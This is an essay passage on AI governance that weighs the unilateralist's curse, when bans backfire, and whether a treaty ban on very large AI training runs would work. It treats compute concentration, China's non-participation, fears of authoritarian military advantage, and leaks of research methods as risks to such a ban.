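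Deferring to national law may only recreate the problem between countries. If each country decides separately whether to allow a technology, the most optimistic country decides for the world. But requiring everyone's consent would let one pessimist block something useful, as either government could block an inspection under the MIRI draft.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that society owes a great deal to people who acted against the majority, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might not have improved the past, but suggest that people used to be too deferential for other reasons and that scientists are less so now. Researchers who resisted official pressure helped give the public strong encryption, which supports the objection. But the essay also accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for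 particular caution, so its case for defiance is weakest where one mistake could do the most damage.

### When a ban backfires

The CFC-11 case alone shows that bans do not reliably make things worse. They almost always do when rule-breakers are hard to detect, need nothing that a government can withhold, and can do serious harm in small numbers. Bans are also more likely to make things worse when people who comply have no good substitute for what they give up, or when the largest actors refuse to take part.

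A ban on very large training runs avoids most of these problems, because such runs need thousands of chips that few companies make or own. The main risk is that a major country refuses to join. Chinese companies have about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. If they alone ignored a halt and expanded their work by half, only about 7.5 percent of the former effort would continue. Someone who fears AI itself would see that as a large improvement. But American developers, who by some estimates are only 90 days ahead, would soon lose their lead.

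Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and gain permanent military superiority. In a military contest, a rival's relative advantage is itself the harm, so someone with that fear cannot dismiss it as a side effect. The same treaty could therefore make one kind of catastrophe less likely and another more likely, unless both countries obey it and can prove that they do.

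Peng's argument is much stronger for small models that people have already downloaded than for unreleased models.

Under a ban on research into new methods, a single researcher who thinks the risk is low can still spread a result. But as long as training a dangerous model takes a data centre, a leaked method mostly helps people whom inspectors can find. Once a few gaming cards are enough, the same leak could help anyone who owns them, and a ban that had worked until then could start to favour people who ignore it.
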